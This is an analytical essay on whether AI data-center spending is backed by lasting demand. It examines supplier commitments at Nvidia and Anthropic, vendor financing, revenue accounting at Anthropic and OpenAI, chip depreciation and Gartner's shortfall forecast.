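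Such contracts are good evidence that construction will continue through 2027. They are weaker evidence that people will pay for the AI, because many of the largest promises come from a few AI laboratories rather than from the businesses and households that use their products. By November 2026, Anthropic had promised to pay its suppliers about $900 billion. In June, its customers had promised to pay it only about $10.8 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Most of these customers pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice.

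### How firmly each promise binds

Announcements are the least binding commitments. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI built data centers with its chips. Nvidia warned its shareholders that the two might never sign a final agreement. Eleven months later, Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's publicized investments in all the leading AI laboratories at nearly $50 billion, about half the maximum announced for OpenAI alone. Announcements can also understate later commitments. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and its minimum is now $44.9 billion.

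Some signed contracts are almost as easy to leave. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion for computing over three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October the total had risen to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything in December. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion after the start of December. If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic would have to find other chips during a shortage.

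A purchase commitment, a promise to buy goods or services in the future, is harder to escape. Nvidia had already built and ordered parts for its H20 chip when the US government began requiring licenses to sell it to China in early 2025. Nvidia could not recover all the money and took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter, according to *Primary documents*, a wiki that quotes the company's filings.

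Take-or-pay contracts go further, because the buyer pays even if it has no use for the service. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. If it had spent only $90 billion with Amazon when the contract ended, it would generally owe the other $20 billion. The seller still has to deliver, and Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract for which Microsoft fails to supply the computers. Microsoft has said that some of the capacity it rents from other companies is arriving late.

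Long leases commit a tenant to a building and its power supply, whatever chips are inside. The data center company TeraWulf has leased about 401 megawatts in Kentucky to Anthropic for 20 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nvidia has signed leases of about 15 years for data centers that it expects to pass on to other companies, its finance chief Colette Kress said in remarks published by Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia's leases alone don't show whether it has found tenants.

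A prepayment is stronger evidence of a buyer's confidence than a promise to pay, because the buyer has already handed over the money. Nvidia comes closest to prepaying in its deals with suppliers. It is paying billions of dollars for packaging lines at the Taiwanese company SPIL, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Locks In Supply Chain Capacity for AI Buildout Through Mid-2029* (2026). As the title suggests, the payments run for years, so Nvidia has yet to pay much of the money.

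With a guarantee, a third company pays if the buyer can't. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus helps finance land, power and buildings for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing, which OpenAI will rent under 20-year leases. Lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's, so their willingness to lend is weak evidence that they think OpenAI will be able to pay.

### What the largest totals contain

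Nvidia's commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Schilling) identifies the $390 billion as supply commitments. Shilov gives a total of $540 billion, including promises to customers.

Memory accounts for much of the increase. The earlier $279 billion came mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026). These contracts move part of the risk of overbuilding from the memory makers to Nvidia.

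| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's supply commitments | $50.3 billion | $390 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue in the quarter | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Commitments as a multiple of quarterly revenue | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Commitments grew nearly eightfold while revenue doubled, partly because memory has become much more expensive and some of the newer agreements run longer. In 2025 Nvidia expected to pay almost all of the $50.3 billion within about 15 months. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Nvidia expects to sell eight times as many chips, but a fall in demand would now cost it far more. If a tenth of the $390 billion went to waste, as the H20 parts did, Nvidia would lose $39 billion. It could absorb that loss, having earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter alone, but its sales would be falling at the same time.

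Anthropic's AI commitments totaled $895.4 billion in a filing of November 2 and $900.9 billion in an amendment eight days later. Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up $276.2 billion, less than a third of the total. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion comes from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing or permits. About half of the total falls due after 2030, and some payments extend to 2045.

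The $895.4 billion total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price, mostly for computing on Google's TPUs. Anthropic could therefore pay more than the total, though the minimum it must pay is lower. Calling the total debt is wrong because Anthropic has not yet received most of the computing.

### Counting the same promise more than once

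Suppose an AI laboratory promises a cloud company $100 for computing. The cloud company orders $50 of chips to provide it, and the chipmaker commits $20 to its own suppliers. The three companies' accounts show $170 of promises. Only $100 of this comes from the laboratory, the customer that will use the computers. The other $70 is part of the cost of serving it, and all $170 depends on the laboratory's future income.

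If the laboratory can pay only $30, the cloud company has to find $20 elsewhere to pay for the chips. If the cloud company cancels the chip order instead, the chipmaker still owes its suppliers $20. The chain of contracts therefore exposes more companies to losses without adding any demand. For each promise, the buyer reports a commitment and the seller reports backlog, so adding up both sides gives $340.

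Amazon's cloud business reported a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110.0 billion commitment makes up about 19 percent of it, so adding Amazon's backlog to Anthropic's commitments would count that amount twice. OpenAI's share of other backlogs was larger a year earlier.

| Seller | Contract backlog | Share from one AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
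| Amazon's cloud business | about $578 billion (September 2026) | Anthropic, 19 percent |
| Microsoft | about $625 billion (December 2025) | OpenAI, about 45 percent |
| Oracle | $523 billion (November 2025) | OpenAI, more than half, if its reported $300 billion contract is included in full |
| CoreWeave | $55.6 billion (September 2025) | OpenAI, up to 40 percent |

The three older figures show how much of these backlogs depended on OpenAI, though they are too old to show how large the backlogs are now. They may also overlap. Microsoft rents computers from CoreWeave, so OpenAI's promise to Microsoft can lead to a second promise, from Microsoft to CoreWeave, for the same machines.

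Public totals can also miss contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found that a reported $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its securities filings. In another arrangement, a financing vehicle borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. The details of that arrangement are spread across the filings of four companies.

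### When the seller finances the buyer

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to or invests in a customer who then buys from that supplier. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 in a startup, and the startup spends the $10 on chips that cost $2.50 to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 back, reports $10 of revenue and $7.50 of gross profit, and owns part of the startup. If the startup fails, the chipmaker has lost only $2.50 in cash. But the sale is poor evidence of demand, because the buyer had no money of its own.

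Nvidia's gross margin is almost exactly the 75 percent in this example. A supplier with a 40 percent margin would have lost $6. Vendor financing is therefore unusually cheap for Nvidia, which makes it unusually tempting.

Telecom equipment makers did the same thing in the late 1990s. By 2000 Lucent, the former equipment arm of AT&T, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, and its Canadian rival Nortel about $3 billion. Many of the borrowers were new phone and internet companies with little revenue, and the equipment makers counted their purchases as sales.

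In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report higher revenue. When customers it had financed failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the future orders.

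Nvidia mostly buys shares in its customers instead of lending to them. A customer can't default on shares, so the investment doesn't push it toward bankruptcy as a loan would, but Nvidia can still lose its money. The investor Tunguz (2026) puts Nvidia's stakes in the startups and neoclouds that buy its chips at $101 billion. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $108.5 billion, according to Fortune. Nvidia had also agreed to buy $29 billion of cloud services, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, and cloud companies are among its main customers.

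Relative to sales, Nvidia's commitments are at least as large as Lucent's were. Lucent's $8 billion was roughly a fifth to a quarter of its annual revenue. Nvidia's investments in AI laboratories, at nearly $50 billion, and its maximum guarantees together equal about a third of its annualized October-quarter revenue. However, the guarantees would cost Nvidia the maximum only if the tenants paid nothing. Nvidia could also cover the loss of all its laboratory investments with one quarter's profit, whereas Lucent was short of cash by 2001.

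Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the old kind of vendor financing. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and will accept up to $42 billion of notes, or IOUs, in place of rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic covered $100 of rent with notes and repaid them after five years, it would owe $156. Until it repaid the notes, the lease would show that Anthropic wants the chips and that Broadcom trusts it to repay, but not that Anthropic's customers can pay for them.

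### The case for these deals

Nvidia's defenders argue that in a shortage, investment creates supply that would not otherwise exist. Nvidia's deals give suppliers a buyer before they build. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced deals with six suppliers of substrates, advanced packaging, chip testing and optical parts, with new capacity due in 2027 and 2028. In November Nvidia added agreements with the substrate makers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, and Kinsus will expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold.

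This is a good answer for payments to suppliers, which do not inflate Nvidia's sales, but it is less convincing for investments in customers. Kress says the laboratories' growth is "limited by compute" and not by demand, so in her view Nvidia's money helps customers serve users who are already waiting. The rationing of AI services in 2026 supports this for the present, but it can't show whether those users will fill data centers that open in 2029.

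The defenders also point out that many buyers pay from their own cash. Hyperscalers bought about $49 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter that ended in July, more than half of its $89 billion in data center sales. Even if the laboratories had spent all of Nvidia's nearly $50 billion on its chips within one year, that would account for only about 11 percent of its revenue at the current pace, so Nvidia is not paying for most of its own sales.

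The other buyers matter more for future growth, though. Estrada (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia's CFO, about half of the company's data center business comes from customers beyond the hyperscalers, and presents these customers as a rebuttal to fears of a bubble. They do make Nvidia less dependent on five or six large companies. But they include the laboratories and neoclouds that rely most on outside money, and Tunguz finds that sales to them grew 25 percent in the quarter, against 13 percent for hyperscalers. Over the same period, the average time customers took to pay Nvidia rose from 45 to 60 days. Large deliveries late in the quarter could have caused this, but so could customers who were short of cash. If payment times kept rising for several quarters, a shortage of cash would become a more likely explanation.

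### Five tests for a contract

A reader can test most AI contracts with five questions:

1. Can the buyer cancel? "At least" usually describes a minimum and "up to" a maximum, so a total that mixes them has no clear meaning. The seller's own obligations also matter, because a buyer can often leave if the data center never opens.

2. Can the buyer pay? The useful comparison is between the payments due in a given year and the money available in that year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could cover that year without any growth. From then until the end of 2030 the payments average at least $117 billion a year, over 70 percent more than its revenue at the third quarter's pace. Its chief executive,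 Dario Amodei, says the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Even if the forecasts are accurate, that leaves about one chance in ten of doing worse.

3. Does the buyer's money come from the seller? Under their 2026 agreements, Google and Amazon have invested about $15 billion in Anthropic and may provide up to $35 billion more, some of it as new computing capacity arrives. The full $50 billion would cover about 22 percent of Anthropic's minimum payments to the two companies. Anthropic would have to find the rest from customers and other investors.

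4. How few buyers account for the total? Four direct customers owed 65 percent of the money that Nvidia was waiting to collect in October 2025, according to figures from Game Industry Library. This measure has a trap, because some direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for someone else. Four manufacturers may serve dozens of final buyers, or ten cloud companies may all depend on OpenAI.

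5. Does the contract outlast the chips? Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years. Amazon's ten-year contract with Anthropic will therefore probably outlast the first chips, and somebody will have to pay for replacements. A short contract leaves the seller with the opposite problem. If a neocloud pays $100 for chips and rents them out for $30 a year, a three-year contract brings in $90 before power and interest. The neocloud can make a profit only if another customer will rent three-year-old chips in a market full of newer ones.

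## What revenue reveals about demand

Payments by final customers are better evidence of demand than chip sales. When Nvidia sells a chip to a cloud company, the sale shows that the company expects somebody to pay for computing later. A law firm that pays for Claude or a student who pays for ChatGPT wants the service for their own use. These payments also respond sooner to changes in demand, because a customer can stop paying within a month, while cloud companies may still be receiving chips they ordered a year earlier.

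Revenue can still be a misleading measure of demand. A business may buy AI for a year only because its competitors do, or a laboratory may sell its service for less than it costs to provide. AI revenue grew extremely fast in 2026 but remained small compared with the cost of construction, and in the autumn it stopped growing at one of the two largest laboratories.

### Revenue and losses at Anthropic and OpenAI

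Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Some slowing is normal as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with about $6.9 billion in the second.

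Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. It mainly blames the computing it rents under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its long-term ones. This extra cost comes from the chip shortage, not from weak demand. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

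The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss was $13.5 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent $1.03.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than the company had hoped for. Landymore, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and customers who were not increasing their spending. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly. Although OpenAI needed investors more than Anthropic did, it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, while Anthropic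 raised $81 billion when it went public in November.

Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are weak evidence about demand for AI in general, because some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic. If they did, Anthropic's revenue should have grown faster in the fourth quarter, which Mowshowitz thinks likely (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If both companies report slow growth, a wider slowdown in demand becomes a better explanation.

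### Why revenue figures for the same company differ

Four times OpenAI's quarterly revenue is $40 billion, which is $10 billion less than the $50 billion figure. Growth during the quarter could explain about half of the difference. For example, if revenue was $2.9 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $3.8 billion in September, the quarterly total would be $10 billion, but twelve times September's revenue would be about $46 billion.

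Some of the rest may come from how OpenAI calculates annualized revenue. Landymore writes that the company adds what it earns from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Subscribers can cancel and users can cut back, so the figure is partly a forecast. Its advantage is speed, since it showed OpenAI's stall in October and November before the company had any fourth-quarter results.

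Sales through partners cause a larger discrepancy. In September several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the lower figure of $50 billion reflects a different accounting method, not a loss of customers. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI had given investors the $70 billion figure so that they could compare it with Anthropic's.

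Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and running the model costs $50. The laboratory earns $30 under either accounting method, but its margin is 30 percent under Anthropic's, which counts $100 as revenue, and 37.5 percent under OpenAI's, which counts $80. Comparisons of the two companies' revenue or profit margins are therefore unreliable unless adjusted for partner sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September, so on the same basis the two laboratories were about equal.

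### How Anthropic gained cash while reporting a huge loss

Anthropic reported several results for the third quarter that seem to contradict one another.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | about $2.6 billion (15 percent of revenue) | Pay in shares and the charitable charges |
| Operating loss | $567 million | Changes in the value of its financing |
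| Net loss | $23.3 billion | Nothing, but most of it involved no payment |
| Free cash flow | Positive | Costs for which no cash has left the company |

The adjusted profit and the operating loss differ by about $3.1 billion. Charitable charges make up $2 billion of that, so pay in shares was probably about $1.1 billion. These charges don't require cash, but they are costs to Anthropic's shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company each time it issues shares.

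Anthropic's enormous net loss comes mostly from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares, because investors raised their valuation of the company. An investor might lend a company $10 in exchange for a note that converts into shares worth $10. If the shares triple in value, the company owes shares worth $30 and records a $20 loss without paying any cash.

The difference was even greater in the first half of the year. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, while Mowshowitz finds positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months to this kind of adjustment.

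Free cash flow can also mislead, because it rises when customers pay in advance or when a company delays paying its suppliers. A laboratory that rents its computers also avoids the capital spending that a data center owner must subtract. The operating result is the best of the four measures for judging whether customers cover a laboratory's costs, provided that one-time charges are clearly stated.

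### What one year of construction has to earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue would justify the data centers that the largest companies are building. It depends on these assumptions:

1. The five largest spenders invest $800 billion in 2026, slightly less than the maximum they planned.
2. They spend 75 percent of it, or $600 billion, on AI.
3. Two-thirds of the $600 billion buys chips and other computing equipment, and one-third buys buildings and power supply, which last 20 years.
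4. Running costs are $30 billion a year. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion pays for about 15 gigawatts, which would use roughly $10 billion of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and other costs make up the remaining $20 billion.
5. The owners want to keep 25 percent of revenue as operating profit, from which they pay interest, taxes and shareholders.

The table spreads the cost of the computing equipment over five years and then over three.

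| Yearly amount | Five years of use | Three years of use |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment ($400 billion) | $80 billion | $133 billion |
| Buildings and power supply ($200 billion) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Running costs | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Total cost | $120 billion | $173 billion |
| Revenue needed for a 25 percent margin | $160 billion | $231 billion |

The data centers built in 2026 must bring in $160 billion a year if they are used for five years, or 44 percent more each year if they are used for only three.

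Users have to pay more than this because the laboratories must also cover staff and other expenses. If laboratories pass on 60 cents of each dollar to data center owners, users must pay about $267 billion a year in the five-year case and $385 billion in the three-year case. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the builders. Much of the equipment they buy in 2026 will only start work in 2027, and Google and Meta use part of it to improve search results and advertisements, which bring in separate revenue. But the builders also have to pay for the data centers they built in 2025 and will build in 2027. If they invested the same amount every year, by the fifth year they would be using five years of purchases at once, and the data centers would need $800 billion a year in revenue.

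### How quickly chips lose value

A dispute over depreciation centers on the difference between $160 billion and $231 billion. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years a company expects to use it. A company that spreads the cost of $100 of chips over five years records $20 each year. If it spreads the cost over three years, it records about $33 each year, so its reported profit is lower even though it paid the same price.

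The argument for a shorter chip life than the usual five or six years is that new chips do far more work for the same money and electricity. If a new chip does four times as much work as an old one, nobody with a choice will pay more than a quarter of the new chip's rent for the old one. The old chip still uses as much power as before, and once its rent falls below its running costs, the owner is better off switching it off, even if it works perfectly.

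In a shortage, customers rent old chips because they cannot get enough new ones, and owners can move chips that are too slow for training to less demanding work. A chip's useful life therefore depends on demand as well as engineering. This makes the assumption that chips stay useful for five years riskier than it looks, because if demand is weaker than expected, owners will earn less from their chips each year and rent them out for fewer years.

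They would then have to record a write-down, or impairment, which is an immediate loss on an asset that can no longer earn back its cost. In the example, a company that planned to use its $400 billion of equipment for five years would still value it at $160 billion after three. If the equipment had become worthless, the company would lose that $160 billion on paper. It would have spent the cash years before, so it could survive if it had no debt, but a neocloud that had borrowed against its chips might not.

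### Gartner's forecast

The best-known warning about insufficient revenue comes from Gartner (2026), which calculated in October that owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12 percent return. Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that Gartner expects providers to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Against the $8.5 trillion needed, Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion of business and consumer AI revenue attributable to the data centers.

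So the owners would receive about 42 percent of what they need. Gartner warns that if spending continues at its current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of it could be at risk of write-downs by the end of 2030. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) explains part of the gap by reporting that Gartner expects companies that own little infrastructure, such as sellers of AI software, to collect more than half of all AI revenue. The consulting firm Bain found a similar mismatch, according to *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026).

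The $3.5 trillion forecast is an estimate of what would happen if companies ignored a revenue shortfall for several years. Companies that see revenue falling short can build less.

The end date also matters a great deal. Suppose spending rises steadily from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, for a total of $7 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years, its owners would have used up only about $3.8 trillion of its value by the end of 2030, because the newest equipment would have up to four years left. If Gartner requires the full $7 trillion back by then, it is asking for much of the money too early. However, its description of the $8.5 trillion does not mention electricity or staff, and including them would raise the requirement. Gartner expects the 12 percent return no earlier than the end of 2032 if spending continues on its present path, so a delay of a few years is possible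 even on its own figures.

The published numbers are hard to reconcile. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects total AI revenue of $4.4 trillion by 2030, of which at most 30 percent will count toward the underlying investments. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is $1.3 trillion, which doesn't match the published $3.6 trillion. These figures probably cover different things, but an outsider can't reproduce the result from them.

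Gartner may also be counting some markets too narrowly. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $66 billion on rented AI infrastructure in 2027. Anthropic alone has committed to pay $70 billion for computing and infrastructure in the 12 months after September 2026. Not all of that is rent of this kind, but one customer's spending should not exceed a whole market's. Gartner has also been raising some of its estimates, and in September it increased its 2026 growth forecast for generative AI models from 110 to 117 percent, according to IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026).

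Gartner's conclusion depends mostly on how fast AI revenue grows. If revenue were $100 billion in 2026 and doubled every year, it would total $3.1 trillion by 2030, not far from Gartner's limit. To total $8.5 trillion, it would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year and reach $5.3 trillion in 2030 alone, probably more than 3 percent of world GDP. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that and OpenAI's slightly faster, but both started small.

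### Forecasts that revenue has already beaten

Predictions that AI revenue would grow slowly have a poor record so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario written to describe very rapid progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

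Todd made the opposite mistake himself. His middle estimate for revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he concedes may be too high. It almost certainly is, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have to roughly double their combined revenue within weeks to reach it. Revenue was the only measure on which he thought he might have been too optimistic, while his forecasts of what AI could do were mostly too cautious. AI can therefore improve faster than expected without customers increasing their spending as quickly.

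The accounting method affects this record slightly. If cloud partners kept a tenth of the $100 billion, the laboratories' own share in July was $90 billion. The superforecasters had expected that figure in December, so revenue would still have reached it five months earlier than forecast.

Todd's review is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of weak revenue, including Gartner's, but it doesn't show that construction will pay for itself. Revenue has to be about 2.4 times Gartner's maximum to meet Gartner's requirement, and the superforecasters missed by much less than that. Revenue could easily exceed most people's expectations and still disappoint data center owners.

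### How dependable the revenue is

Most of Anthropic's revenue is too new to have faced a yearly renewal. The company earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later, so at least 92 percent of the later figure comes from new customers or higher spending by existing ones. Nobody knows yet how many of these customers will still be paying this much in a few years.

Companies usually report renewals as net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then. The measure can hide departures. If ten customers paid $100 each last year, and three have left while the other seven now pay $200 each, retention is 140 percent. The number of customers who leave is therefore also useful, because heavy users can cut their spending as quickly as they raised it. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the research firm PitchBook (2026)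 also questioned whether the company's retention figure would hold up under standard accounting rules.

Much of the revenue comes from customers who use AI to write software. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the filing, names the coding assistant Claude Code as the biggest reason for Anthropic's growth. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, and together with business customers it brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Programmers are good customers for AI because they can run a program to check whether it works. Other professions often need an expert to check the output, so success in coding may not carry over to them. Programmers can also easily switch to a rival's model.

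Some AI companies' revenue comes from other AI companies. For example, a startup might charge each user $20 a month for a coding tool and pay a laboratory $25 for the model behind it. Of the laboratory's $25 in revenue, $20 comes from the user and $5 from the startup's investors. If the investors stop paying, the startup has to raise its price or close. Cloud revenue also includes investors' money, on a larger scale. Google's quarterly cloud revenue rose 82 percent in a year to $24.8 billion, and CFO Dive quotes the company's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeded capacity. Anthropic is one of Google's large cloud customers, so part of this revenue is money that Anthropic received from its own customers and investors.

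At Anthropic, at least, prices seem on average to cover the direct cost of serving customers. PitchBook estimated the company's gross margin at about 44 percent in the second quarter, which implies that service sold for $100 cost about $56 to provide. Some heavy users may still cost more than they pay. The margin also has to pay for research, without which customers would move to better models.

Anthropic's falling prices, through new model versions and discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Revenue still grew by 47 percent, compared with about 52 percent without the reductions, so customers used considerably more at the lower prices, as one would expect of a useful technology that is becoming cheaper.

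Investors are counting on far more growth. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue in 2030, at a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent, to justify a $965 billion valuation. That is five to seven times its third-quarter pace. When Anthropic went public, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion.

### Whether business customers gain

A business will keep paying for AI only if the AI saves or earns more than it costs. Suppose a company pays a programmer $150,000 a year and spends $15,000 on AI for them. If AI saves 20 percent of the programmer's time but checking its work takes up 8 percent, the net saving is 12 percent, or $18,000, and the company gains $3,000. If checking takes 12 percent, the company loses $3,000. A small change in the quality of the output can therefore determine whether a contract is worth renewing.

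The evidence on actual gains is mixed. The gains that technical workers reported to METR are their own estimates, and people are not very good at judging their own productivity. Hong links to a *Fortune* report that OpenAI's own research found no correlation between how much companies use AI and their revenue per employee. The finding is notable because OpenAI would have liked the opposite result. But revenue per employee depends far more on the industry than on software, and a company that uses AI to cut costs may pass the savings on to customers.

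Spending figures suggest that businesses are interested but careful. In May, Gartner (2026) reported that technology suppliers and hyperscalers dominated the AI market and that other businesses had not yet used their full spending power. By September it had raised its 2026 growth forecast from 28 to 39 percent for platforms on which businesses build their own AI applications. IANS reports that these businesses want help controlling costs and tracking usage so they can judge whether the applications succeed. Customers who measure results are more likely to cancel useless products and to renew useful ones when money is short.

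Workers have also adopted AI faster than most forecasters expected. Todd reports that they expected workers to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Use could still grow a great deal if AI can do the remaining tasks well.

### Readings that would separate lasting demand from speculation

Several figures that companies already publish, or could publish, would help to answer the question during 2027.

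| Measure | Sign of lasting demand | Sign of speculation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by customers who joined a year ago | It holds steady or rises after discounts end | It falls, and new trial customers hide the loss |
| Usage after a price cut | It grows by more than the price fell | It barely changes |
| Source of the money | Mostly businesses and households outside the AI industry | Mostly AI startups that depend on investors |
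| Type of work | Revenue from law, medicine or administration catches up with coding | Coding still accounts for most of the growth |
| Rent for three-year-old chips | Well above running costs, even when new chips are plentiful | Close to running costs |
| Revenue compared with capital spending | Revenue grows faster for several years | Capital spending grows faster |

Spending by existing customers is probably the most informative measure of demand, because these customers have tried the product and know what it is worth to them. Rental prices for old chips are currently the hardest to interpret, because the shortage keeps them high whether or not users gain much from AI.

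The chip shortage also makes revenue a less reliable measure of demand. A laboratory without spare chips can't serve more customers, so its revenue may stop growing while people are still waiting to buy. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn may be partly due to this, although its staff reportedly blamed the customers. Weak demand would be the better explanation if OpenAI had unused computing capacity in October and November, or cut prices without attracting more use. If it was still limiting how much its users could do, the flat revenue would reflect the supply of chips more than demand.

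## What would continue after a crash

If AI revenue disappointed and investors stopped paying for new data centers, the industry would stop growing long before it lost what it already had. Installed chips would keep running, and customers would keep using them. For a year or two, the leading laboratories could train much larger models by taking chips from other work. After that, progress would depend on how long the lack of new money and new chips lasted.

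### What would remain and what would go

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world had AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s around the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of that computing power. Chips would remain usable after a bankruptcy, and creditors would sell them, probably at low prices. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that a company with enough cash and conviction could use them to speed up its own research.

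Trained models cost almost nothing to store, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep it even if its developer goes bankrupt. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that any new ability of the leading models will become widely available in less than a year. So even if every leading laboratory closed, other developers could start again from models less than a year behind the best public ones.

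Many researchers would lose their jobs or see their shares become worthless. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, expects them to find other uses for their skills in the long run. After the dot-com crash, startups could hire good developers for less than during the boom. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht thinks the leading laboratories would lose only a little talent, because many of their staff are "missionaries not mercenaries". But Meta has offered top OpenAI engineers signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that money matters to at least some of them.

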